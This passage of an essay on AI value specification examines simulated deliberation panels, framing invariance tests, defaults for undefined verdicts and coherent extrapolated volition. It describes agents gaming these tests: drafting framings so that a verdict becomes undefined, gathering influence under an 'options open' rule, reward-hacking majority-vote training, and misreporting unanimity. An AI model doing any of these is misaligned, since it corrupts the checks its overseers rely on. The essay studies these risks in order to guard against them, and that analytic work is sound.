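These rules determine which judgments an agent can use, but they don't explain why the others vary. Armstrong infers from the survey answers about Communist and American reporters that many respondents' values were underdetermined. He thinks most people had mild attachments to both press freedom and national loyalty, and that the first question made one more prominent. If so, it is a mistake to ask which answer expressed their real values. He expects people's values to be even less settled on future issues because they haven't fitted those issues into a moral framework, and several frameworks might fit. The land question is an example, since nobody has ever had to decide what to do with enough resources for ten billion lives.

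This may well be right about the land, but the surveys alone don't establish it. A long column of figures has one correct total, even if someone adding it up gets a different answer each day. People who chose inconsistently between Tversky and Kahneman's gambles were making errors by their own standards, because nobody chose the worse pair when the combined results were visible. The survey respondents never had a similar chance to compare their answers.

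A realist about value would extend this to moral questions in general. On this view, whether A is better than C doesn't depend on what the panel thinks, so if two framings lead to conflicting verdicts, at least one has misled the panel. Some philosophers think similarly about vague words, holding that an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although we can never discover it. If the realist is right, the unanimity rule is only a cautious way of handling evidence, and it will sometimes withhold a correct answer because one text misled the panel.

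Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition distinguishes two ways a person's extrapolated wishes can fail to settle a question. Spread means the result is random or unpredictable, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle means the wishes conflict with themselves, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. A panel shows spread if it prefers A under 70% of framings and is content with whichever verdict it reaches. It is muddled if it regrets choosing A and would also have regretted choosing C. The unanimity rule returns "undefined" in both cases, so an auditor should record which one it was. There can also be an answer despite spread, because Yudkowsky uses the term for results that are fixed but too hard to compute as well.

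Carlsmith considers the same problem for the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what an idealized version of them would value. The order in which a fully informed person learned things might affect the values they end up with. They would also still have to decide how to weigh conflicting intuitions, because facts alone don't determine that.

One response he discusses is to hope that a wide range of starting points and methods of reflection would converge on roughly the same values. Nobody has shown this, and someone would still need to say which methods count. Relying on this hope risks nothing only for someone whose values are still open, because they would find every outcome equally acceptable if reflection didn't converge. A person who already cares deeply about preserving species could lose something important by submitting the question to a process that might lead almost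 anywhere.

The other response is to tolerate indeterminacy. We can't say exactly who is bald, but some people clearly are. Likewise, Carlsmith's possible idealized selves may disagree about much, but hardly any would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would still be a mistake for him. This response is close to the unanimity rule, with idealized selves in place of framings, except that it accepts near-unanimity. That is safe for a single judgment but brings back the problems of thresholds when an agent combines many judgments.

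### Evidence that could separate error from indeterminacy

Suppose one panel prefers A to C after starting from f1, and another prefers C to A after starting from f2. An auditor can learn something by giving each panel the other's framing and full deliberation record.

| Panel that preferred A | Panel that preferred C | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with A | Switches to A | The second panel had missed something |
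| Switches to C | Stays with C | The first panel had missed something |
| Stays with A | Stays with C | The question has more than one stable verdict |
| Switches to C | Switches to A | The panels follow whatever they read last, or are muddled |

If only one panel changes its verdict after the panels exchange records, that is the clearest sign of error, especially if that panel can say what it had overlooked and a panel that saw neither framing agrees. It isn't conclusive, because one record may be better written, so the auditor should repeat the exchange with both records in plain language.

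Varying how carefully panels can deliberate provides another kind of evidence, much as varying time pressure does in Goldin and Reck's method. Suppose that after one round of discussion, 80% of panels prefer A to C under f1 and 30% do under f2. After 100 rounds, the figures are 79% and 76%. The longer discussion changed the result under f2 much more than under f1, which suggests that f2 was misleading at first. If the figures were still 80% and 30% after 100 rounds, indeterminacy would be more plausible, though a mistaken principle adopted early on could have the same effect.

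The auditor can also add questions with known answers to the same deliberation. If panels that read f2 make more mistakes about population figures and species ranges, f2 probably interferes with their reasoning. That would be a reason to distrust their value judgments too, even without an answer key.

If the panels still disagree after exchanging records, deliberating for longer and answering every factual question correctly, a determined realist can say that one side has made an error nobody will ever detect. That may be true, but a designer who defines value as whatever the panel concludes cannot tell which side is wrong.

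## What an agent should do when the verdict is undefined

An agent that gets no verdict on the land must still either use it or leave it alone, and leaving it alone has effects too. In a steady population of ten billion people who live to about eighty, roughly 125 million die each year, so each year of delay means that many people miss the extra decades that option B (longer lives) would have given them. The designer therefore has to choose a default, which is what the agent does when a verdict is undefined.

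In the earlier example, the panel ranked the options A, B, C under one framing and B, C, A under the other. The unanimity rule keeps only the judgment that B is better than C (preserved nature). Six plausible defaults then lead to quite different results.

| Default | Result for the land | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | C | What counts as the status quo |
| Choose any option that no other definitely beats | A or B | The definite comparisons |
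| Choose the option whose worst ranking is best | B | The full ranking under every framing |
| Keep options open | C for now | What each option would make impossible later |
| Divide the resource | A mixture | Whether the land can be divided, and into what shares |
| Ask living people | Whatever they choose | Their answer to a question that someone has to word |

### How each default can misfire

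Keeping the status quo selects C, although the panel ranked B above C under both framings. The designer can fix this by telling the agent to depart from the status quo whenever another option definitely beats it. But the status quo isn't always obvious. If a mining company is about to clear the land, the agent could claim to preserve the status quo either by stopping the company or by not interfering. An agent that can act before the panel deliberates could also arrange a status quo it likes.

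Allowing the agent to choose any unbeaten option rules out C but leaves it free to pick A or B for its own convenience. A random draw between the two would remove that freedom. If one more framing put C above B, all three options would be unbeaten, and the agent could choose any of them.

The worst-ranking rule picks B because B never comes lower than second, whereas A and C each come last once. However, the result depends on which other options are on the list. If someone adds two slightly worse versions of A, which the panel always ranks just below A, then B falls to fourth under the first framing, while A never comes lower than third. The rule now picks A, even though nobody would choose either of the added options.

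Keeping options open favours leaving the land alone for now, since development could destroy species for good. The panel ranked B above C, but that doesn't count against a pause, because C means leaving the land alone permanently. The panel might rank a ten-year pause differently, so the designer should add it to the list of options. Without a deadline, the agent could keep renewing the pause until it had brought about C. An agent instructed to keep its options open also has a reason to gather resources and influence it might need later.

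Dividing the land could give life to five billion additional people and forty more years to everyone now alive. It works badly if the species need the whole area, or if half a medical programme achieves nothing. The shares are also open to dispute. If the parties bargain over them, the result depends heavily on what happens when they fail to agree. If the land then stays as it is, C's advocate can refuse every offer.

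Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes an extreme example of this, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if bargaining fails, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the future the other 99% want is good. To the majority, the lottery is worth

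0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in return for not creating the hell.

Returning the question to living people has the advantage that they can change their minds and have to live with the result. But only the people who would gain from B can vote. Somebody also has to word the ballot, and framing can influence voters. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, accepts that this default isn't neutral either: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

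### Who gains from an undefined verdict

Suppose the panel is comparing only B and C, has preferred B under every framing so far, and will leave the land alone if the verdict is undefined. An agent that finds C easier to carry out then needs just one admissible framing that leads the panel to prefer C. If 1% of the framings it drafts would do this and get past the checker, drafting 300 gives it a 95% chance of finding one.

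An agent that prefers B has the opposite incentive. If five framings in a pool of 100 favour C, it has to get all five excluded, perhaps by complaining that they are loaded or confusing. Under the unanimity rule, making a verdict undefined is therefore easier than making it defined again. A 90% threshold would make sabotage harder, because the same pool would support B and an agent that wanted C would have to add at least six more framings favouring C to make the verdict undefined.

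Both kinds of interference resemble good auditing, because auditors also reward people for finding reversals and discard misleading texts. An agent that does either for its own benefit may produce the same records as an honest tester.

Choosing the default gives the designer much the same influence as choosing the original framing. A designer who waits until the verdict comes back undefined can get C by appealing to the status quo, B by appealing to the worst rankings, or a half chance of A by drawing lots between the unbeaten options. Choosing the default before testing prevents this unless the designer can already predict that the verdict on the land will be undefined, in which case naming C as the default amounts to choosing C. Fixing one default for a large class of questions helps, because a rule that gives the designer the desired result on the land may give unwelcome results elsewhere.

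Yudkowsky would similarly limit the programmers to about three attempts at the whole procedure if one way of working out what humanity wants gives an unacceptable answer. He equates this to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). By the same measure, a free choice among six defaults gives up to 2.6 bits. He would call it gerrymandering if the programmers searched many acceptable definitions for one that suited them especially well. Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

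The designer should also keep people who would benefit from the result from writing or approving the framings. This isn't fully possible in the land case, because nearly everyone alive would gain from B. It is more important to exclude the agent that will act on the verdict and any copies of it.

Simulated people might also act strategically if they know the default. Arbital describes a version of coherent extrapolated volition in which extrapolated versions of the people who contributed to the AI can veto the result for humanity as a whole. After a veto, the AI computes a fallback that leaves out any part of a person's reasoning that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. The contributors might veto an acceptable result because they prefer the fallback, so the proposal removes that consideration from their extrapolated reasoning and has them judge only whether the result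 is too horrible to allow. For a panel, it might be enough to keep the default secret.

### Trading down through an unranked option

A more theoretical objection is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can make a series of permissible choices and end up with something definitely worse than what it started with. In the earlier case, B was unranked against any version of A that creates between 9.1 and 12.5 billion people. Let A be the original plan for ten billion people and A+ a plan for eleven billion. A+ is definitely better than A, but B isn't ranked against either.

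An agent that may choose any unbeaten option could trade A+ for B and then trade B for A. Its rules allow each trade, but the two together lose a billion lives. This couldn't happen if the panel considered A and B exactly equal, because A+ would then be definitely better than B. If exploitable agents are irrational, as the objection assumes, the designer would have to fill in every gap in the ranking.

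In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley credits an example of this kind to the philosopher Ruth Chang and replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is definitely worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps B. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no definite preference for A over B.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. In this example, the policy could require the agent to act against its preferences only if it made the agent keep B when B was definitely worse than A. But then both A and B would be definitely worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would never have given up A+.

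Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that only the options still available should affect a choice. Once A+ is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost. He thinks the mistake is the first trade, of A+ for B, which a cautious agent should refuse because it can lead to something definitely worse than A+ but not to anything definitely better.

That caution protects the agent here, but Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which it causes the loss. Suppose the agent holds the plan for 11 billion additional people, and an exploiter offers these replacements in order:

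1. a plan for 10.9 billion additional people
2. a plan for 10.8 billion
3. B, with eighty extra years for each existing person
4. a worse version of B, with 79 extra years

The series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer. If it refuses all four, it keeps the plan for 11 billion.

The agent reasons backwards from the final offer. There it might accept the 79 years, because they are unranked against 11 billion additional people. Refusing the 80 years would therefore risk getting 79, with no prospect of anything definitely better than 80, so a cautious agent would take the 80. This means that when the exploiter offers the plan for 10.8 billion, the agent is choosing between that plan and the 80 years, and could pick either. Refusing the plan for 10.9 billion at the start would therefore risk getting 10.8 billion, again with no prospect of anything definitely better. So the agent accepts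 the first offer and loses 100 million lives that it could have kept by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy blocks this series too. An agent that has turned down 80 years will refuse 79, and one that has turned down 10.9 billion will refuse 10.8 billion. So the disagreement is over whether an agent may take past options into account. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks how capable artificial agents will behave. A designer mainly needs an agent that doesn't needlessly give up lives, and one that keeps a list of everything it has turned down seems good enough.

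The assumption that the agent knows its future offers is harder to satisfy. Suppose it has given up A+ for B and then learns that the treatment will add only forty years instead of eighty. The original plan for ten billion people is now better than B under every framing. Taken literally, the policy still forbids the agent from switching to that plan, because it is worse than A+. The designer should therefore let a preference between the remaining options override the policy when it holds under every framing.

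The policy also makes an agent that has chosen B over A+ refuse every plan for fewer than eleven billion people as long as it can keep B. The agent behaves as if the panel had ranked B above those plans, although the panel never did. An arbitrary early choice can therefore settle a comparison the panel left undefined, and whoever controls the order of the offers may be able to decide which way it is settled.

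Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. A small improvement to one needn't make it the better option. She holds that by committing to one such option, a person can gain a reason to stick with it. This would explain why an agent that had committed to an option should treat that choice as more than a sunk cost. But if the agent makes the commitment, the reason comes from the agent rather than from the people whose values it is supposed to follow. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that the usual argument from small improvements to incomplete rankings need not reveal a problem for rational choice.

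### Where humanity's extrapolated wishes don't agree

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, without strong opposition. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If people's wishes are too chaotic overall, an early version of the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he opposes forcing the procedure to give an answer anyway.

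In the land example, not intervening differs from choosing C. The AI wouldn't develop the land, but it wouldn't necessarily stop anyone else from doing so, and the outcome might depend on who acted first.

Yudkowsky also proposes that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, modest agreement might be enough to prevent an extinction on the land, but not to fill it with ten billion people.

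Supporters of B could reply that they also want to prevent something, the deaths of people at eighty. If wording decided what counted as prevention, the framing problem would return. Yudkowsky's criterion is how much of the future an action rules out. The AI needs less agreement to steer humanity away from a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. This criterion depends less on wording, but someone still has to decide how to measure a range of futures.

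He changed his mind within two days and partly withdrew these rules in the same document. He came to think they were better suited to a world for people to live in than to the AI's starting procedure. If people can change the starting rules only by compromise, they may never be able to remove the requirement to compromise. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the procedure completely if they agreed strongly enough.

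According to Arbital's later account, the AI should ignore questions on which people's wishes don't cohere, such as pizza toppings, and still act on those where they do, such as not being killed. If wishes don't seem to cohere on any question, the designers have probably chosen a poor definition of what people want.

The same account considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three toppings at once, work out which one the person would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. If that answer varied wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the helper could go back to one of the other three methods. Arbital doesn't specify which one, and the choice hardly matters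 for a pizza. On the land question, each method could give a different result, and measuring enjoyment might give no weight to species that nobody would miss.

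## How a verdict can pass every test and still be wrong

A default matters only when a verdict fails its tests. The agent acts directly on a verdict that passes, so any flaw the tests can't detect affects what the agent does. Suppose the panel ranks C (preserved nature) first under every framing and briefing, but stops doing so when it learns that the species have already died out. That verdict is both invariant and responsive, but it could still be wrong.

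It isn't obvious what "wrong" means here. A realist can say that the panel has misjudged what is valuable. But if a designer defines value as whatever the panel concludes, the panel can't be mistaken about it. Even so, few designers would accept every conclusion. For example, if someone secretly gave the simulated panellists a drug that made them adore wilderness, hardly anyone would think the drug had made preserved nature more valuable.

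The designer presumably wants to know what certain people would conclude by thinking, so a verdict counts as wrong here if manipulation produced it or if it depends on a feature of the simulation that those people would reject. For example, the simulation might make everyone slightly more agreeable than they really are, so that all twelve panellists defer to whoever speaks first. The real people would probably disown a verdict reached that way, but someone would have to explain the problem to them, and the explanation would need its own framing. Asking the simulated panellists would be worse, because they might be too agreeable to object.

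### Causes that every run shares

An invariance test can't reveal anything that affects every run in the same way.

The most obvious shared cause is the simulator. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 people had chosen. A majority vote of the models was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently.

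Kohli measures this loss with a formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Twelve panellists who all run on one model would probably be worth even fewer independent votes.

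A fact missing from every briefing can have the same effect. Suppose nobody mentions that the medical treatments in option B (longer lives) would work just as well without the land. The panel might then rank B first under every framing, when it could have had both B and C. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents who read the same feed still accepted a rumour more than half the time after a majority vote. A judge who reviewed their reports didn't bring the rate below half either, even with access to the original material. The agents' explanations could differ and still rely on the same unverified connection.

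A fixed list of options can also produce agreement. If most panellists would prefer to divide the land but can rank only A, B and C, they could all settle on B as the least bad. Letting the panel add options before it votes would help, if a panellist thinks of dividing the land.

An idea that captures every deliberator is harder to protect against. Carlsmith raises the possibility that, on the way to full information, a single idea would take over every version of him, whatever he did to avoid it, and still be wrong in some sense. Suppose every panel eventually finds an argument that only untouched places have value, and can never take another view seriously again. Running more framings would only produce more captured panels, and longer deliberation would give each one more time to find the argument.

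A sound argument that convinced everyone would leave the same record as an idea that merely captured everyone. Carlsmith doubts that the two can be told apart if value depends on idealized attitudes. But he also suggests that fully informed minds may be able to value anything at all, in which case it would be surprising for one idea to capture them all.

### How much a pass should reassure an auditor

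Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a flaw of this kind forces the panel to agree. With the flaw, the verdict always passes the invariance test. Without it, the verdict passes half the time. These numbers are invented, but they give the following results for 100 verdicts:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw forces agreement | 20 | 0 |
| No such flaw | 40 | 40 |

Sixty verdicts pass, and twenty of those have the flaw. A pass therefore raises the probability that a verdict has the flaw to one third.

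The test is still worth running because it removes the forty verdicts that change with framing. The share of verdicts that are stable and free of the flaw rises from 40% before the test to 67% among those that pass. But adding framings can't remove any of the twenty flawed verdicts. If π is the prior probability of the flaw and *s* is the chance that a verdict without it passes, then

P(flaw | pass) = π / (π + (1 − π)s)

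If the auditor makes the test so strict that only 10% of unflawed verdicts pass, the probability that a passing verdict has the flaw rises to 71%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in repeated measurements. In one example, a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred contains a contaminant that makes the test return "Britain" 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. After five "Britain" results in a row, the probability that the pot is British is about 95%. After twenty, it has fallen to about 62%, because an uncontaminated pot would almost certainly have produced at least one "Italy" result by then. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had condemned.

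Perfect agreement about the pot is suspicious because reliable tests should sometimes disagree. But any sensible panel should prefer eighty-year lives to eighty-day ones under all sixty framings, so for that question *s* is close to 1 and a pass leaves the probability of the flaw at about 20%. Perfect agreement should worry the auditor more on the land question, where a sound panel might well reverse itself occasionally.

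Passing a test makes the flaw less likely only if flawed panels fail that test more often than sound ones. If a panel passed a responsiveness check that caught half the flawed panels and no sound ones, the probability that it was flawed would fall from one third back to 20%. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which applied morally irrelevant changes to 1,000 cases, similarly concludes that invariance testing "detects failures of robustness more reliably than it certifies success".

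### Simulated panels that agree for the wrong reasons

Experiments with simulated deliberation show several of these causes. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, had two copies of a small language model debate 362 topics from an internet forum. One copy played an analyst who relies on evidence, and the other an ethicist who focuses on values. Nobody told them to agree, but the average similarity of their final positions (maximum 1) was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

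These scores compare the general meaning of two texts rather than their verdicts, so texts with opposite verdicts can still score as similar. "We should develop the land" and "we should never develop the land", for example, share a subject and most of their words. One debate that Reza describes as polarizing still ended with a score of 0.77.

In another 100 debates, Reza gave both agents a contrarian role. Under a neutral moderator, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Under a consensus-building moderator, most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, although the agents reported about the same confidence in their arguments as they had under the neutral one. Reza shows the shift in the distribution but doesn't give an average. A designer who appoints a consensus-building moderator for the land panel may get agreement under every framing, and the invariance test won't show why, because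 every run has the same moderator.

A verdict can also be stable because the panellists rarely change position. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the film in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a murder defendant. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout each played all twelve jurors in nine runs. Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended without a unanimous verdict.

In the standard version, where the instructions assigned eleven guilty votes and one not guilty, GPT-4o's jurors changed an average of one vote per run. A majority vote would have convicted the defendant every time. An auditor who reworded the case file might find the same verdict under each wording, because the assigned votes largely determined it. Asking the jurors to keep an open mind made no difference with GPT-4o but raised the number of changes with Llama from two to six. Some agents, mostly Llama's, also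 announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't, so an auditor should count the votes rather than trust the transcript.

Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because its developer trained it more heavily on human feedback. That is a hypothesis, since the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people change their minds because of what others say. Six agents playing Korean citizens, three on each side of a policy question, spoke once in each of three rounds. Depending on the model, 41–50% of agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the experiment with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements, and 39–44% changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups ended in nearly the same place on average in both versions.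 Most of the movement didn't depend on the other agents, though they had some influence, mainly on the one question that had divided the simulated citizens before the discussion.

With their main model, groups ended with similar majorities on six of seven questions, whether they had started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly split. On five of the seven, the views of actual Koreans lay outside the range of the groups' final results. The groups had moved towards the side that most of the simulated citizens chose when surveyed alone, which suggests that the model's own leaning pulled them there. An auditor could easily mistake the similar results for convergence.

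Adding one line to the prompt to remind agents of their starting position cut the share who changed sides from 40–50% to between 0% and 27%. An auditor could not have told the two kinds of panel apart by reading the discussions, because groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well for the quality of their reasons as groups in which 47% of agents did.

Jang and colleagues then simulated a real deliberation from 2017, in which a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them discuss the question in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

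| | Start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

The six models came from four developers and started from very different positions, but every simulation ended with a majority against resuming construction. An auditor who ran all six to check them against one another would have found that they all produced the outcome the real panel rejected.

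The comparison is imperfect because the real panel spent three days together and could question experts, while each agent had five facts about the person it represented and a short summary to read. The real panel's answer may also be wrong. But the simulation was supposed to show what these people would conclude, and no one could have told from the agreement among six models that it had failed.

### From a proxy to the idealized deliberation

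That simulation only had to match three days of ordinary discussion. An idealized deliberation would last much longer and go far beyond anything its participants have experienced, so the designer needs a reason to think the proxy's stability would carry over to it.

Whether a stable verdict is likely to be right depends on why the proxy is stable. If panellists keep ranking C first because they understand what an extinction involves, better-informed panellists may well agree with them. If they keep ranking it first because they hardly ever change their minds, like GPT-4o's jurors, real people with centuries to think could reach a different verdict. The proxy may also be stable only because it stops before anyone discovers the argument that would divide an idealized panel in its third century of deliberation.

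The designer can test whether ten-round simulations predict the results of thousand-round ones, whether weaker models predict the results of stronger ones, and whether any of them predict the results of real citizens' panels. Each success makes the next step more credible, but nobody can check the final step, which is whether the longest simulation predicts the result of the idealized deliberation.

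A different problem arises if invariance is part of the definition of value, because the agent then only predicts both the verdict and its invariance. A poor predictor can make the verdict look more stable than it is. Suppose the agent thinks that each of sixty framings has a 60% chance of leading the panel to rank A (more people) first. Its best guess for each framing is A, so a list of its best guesses shows perfect invariance. But if the sixty results were independent, the chance of A coming first under all of them would be 0.6^60, or practically zero.

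The designer should therefore ask the agent for the probability that all sixty verdicts agree, rather than for sixty separate predictions. But that probability depends on how the agent thinks the deliberators reason. If the agent wrongly believes that wording never affects them, it will report that the verdicts almost certainly agree, and it will never see a result that corrects this belief.

### Control over the test

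The tests are meant to limit the influence of whoever writes the framing and the briefing, but some of that influence passes to whoever designs the tests.

Whether a verdict passes can depend heavily on which framings are in the pool. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that narration tinted with particular values reversed models' decisions 21 percentage points more often than a plain paraphrase did, while a more vivid narrative made no difference on average. A tester could therefore make a verdict more likely to pass by filling the pool with vivid retellings, or more likely to fail by using value-tinted ones.

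The person who certifies equivalence could get the same result from a mixed pool by ruling that the value-tinted texts change the question. Whoever sets the threshold could allow a difference of 25 points instead of 10. The choice of parties affects which objections the panel hears, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the way the question is asked can also change the verdict.

Someone who can predict the results can choose, from many reasonable test designs, one that the verdict will pass, much as a designer could choose among sixty draft framings. The record would contain only that test.

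Someone who controls the test has less power than someone who writes the framing, because a test can only accept or reject the panel's answer. But if the default is option C, leaving the land alone, then rejecting a verdict for B has the same effect as choosing C.

### Training a system to pass

A developer who knows that a simulated panel must give stable answers will probably train it to give them, but that training may not improve the panel's deliberation at all.

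In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model when its answer to a science problem matched the majority of its own attempts. Eventually it answered "0" to unrelated problems. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model that learned competition mathematics from its own majority answers became consistent much faster than one that learned from the correct answers, but its accuracy didn't improve to match.

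A responsiveness check would catch a panel that always gave the same answer, but training can have a less obvious effect, which is to turn a narrow lead into a unanimous verdict. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites work in which rewards of this kind, given without correct answers, pushed models towards whatever answer was most common at the start. A panel that ranks A first in 55% of runs could come to rank it first in all of them, even though training had given nobody a new reason to prefer it.

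The closest evidence on moral questions is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model practised moral argument and rewarded its own answers. Its verdicts became more direct, and hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of responses on a separate test. But when each side of a dispute told the story, the model sided with both narrators almost as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%). The share of cases in which it accepted the user's framing rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.5%. A second model confirmed this increase, but the two models' estimates of the rate differed considerably.

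Consistency training can help when a question has a correct answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding similar answers to paraphrased questions also made a model more accurate on trivia, probably because correct answers tend to recur across wordings while invented ones vary. Consistency training might also improve value judgments, if sound reasons lead to the same conclusion from different starting points. But without an answer key, the developer can't tell whether training has strengthened a sound reason or a shared prejudice.

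A developer can get much the same result without training anything, by building twenty panels and keeping the one that passes most often.

### Held-out framings, other simulators and published rules

The auditor can keep some framings hidden from the developer. This catches a panel that has learned to handle particular texts, but the hidden framings should differ from the developer's in kind as well as wording. A panel trained on shuffled lists will probably pass a test that uses a new shuffled list, but it may still change its verdict when a framing uses a word like "newcomers".

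The reserved set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits twenty panels whose verdicts each reverse on 5% of framings, and their weaknesses are unrelated, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes a test with sixty framings. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or write new framings for each one.

Running the deliberation on another simulator can expose a flaw that only one model has. Suppose that 5 of the 20 percentage points in the earlier calculation came from such flaws and the other 15 from flaws that all models share. If a second model always exposed the first kind and always reached the same verdict as a sound panel, the probability of a flaw after a pass would fall from 33% to 27%.

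That gain is modest, and current models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better simulators may not be more independent.

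Adding a model from a different family still helps more than adding another prompt. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product labels, and their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement, because it shows that the verdict depends on the choice of simulator. An auditor who can afford it should also run some panels of real people, even if they deliberate for only a few days.

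Publishing the rules before anyone runs the panel prevents the designer from choosing a test after seeing its result. The rules should name the pool's authors, the certifiers, the parties, the threshold and the number of attempts. Ideally, they should cover many questions at once, like the default. But a developer could use the published rules to guide training.

The auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the reserved framings secret until the test is over. Publishing a digital fingerprint of these texts in advance would let outsiders confirm afterwards that nobody had replaced them. The options and the briefing should be public from the start, since an outsider might notice that the options leave out dividing the land, or that the treatments in B don't need the land.
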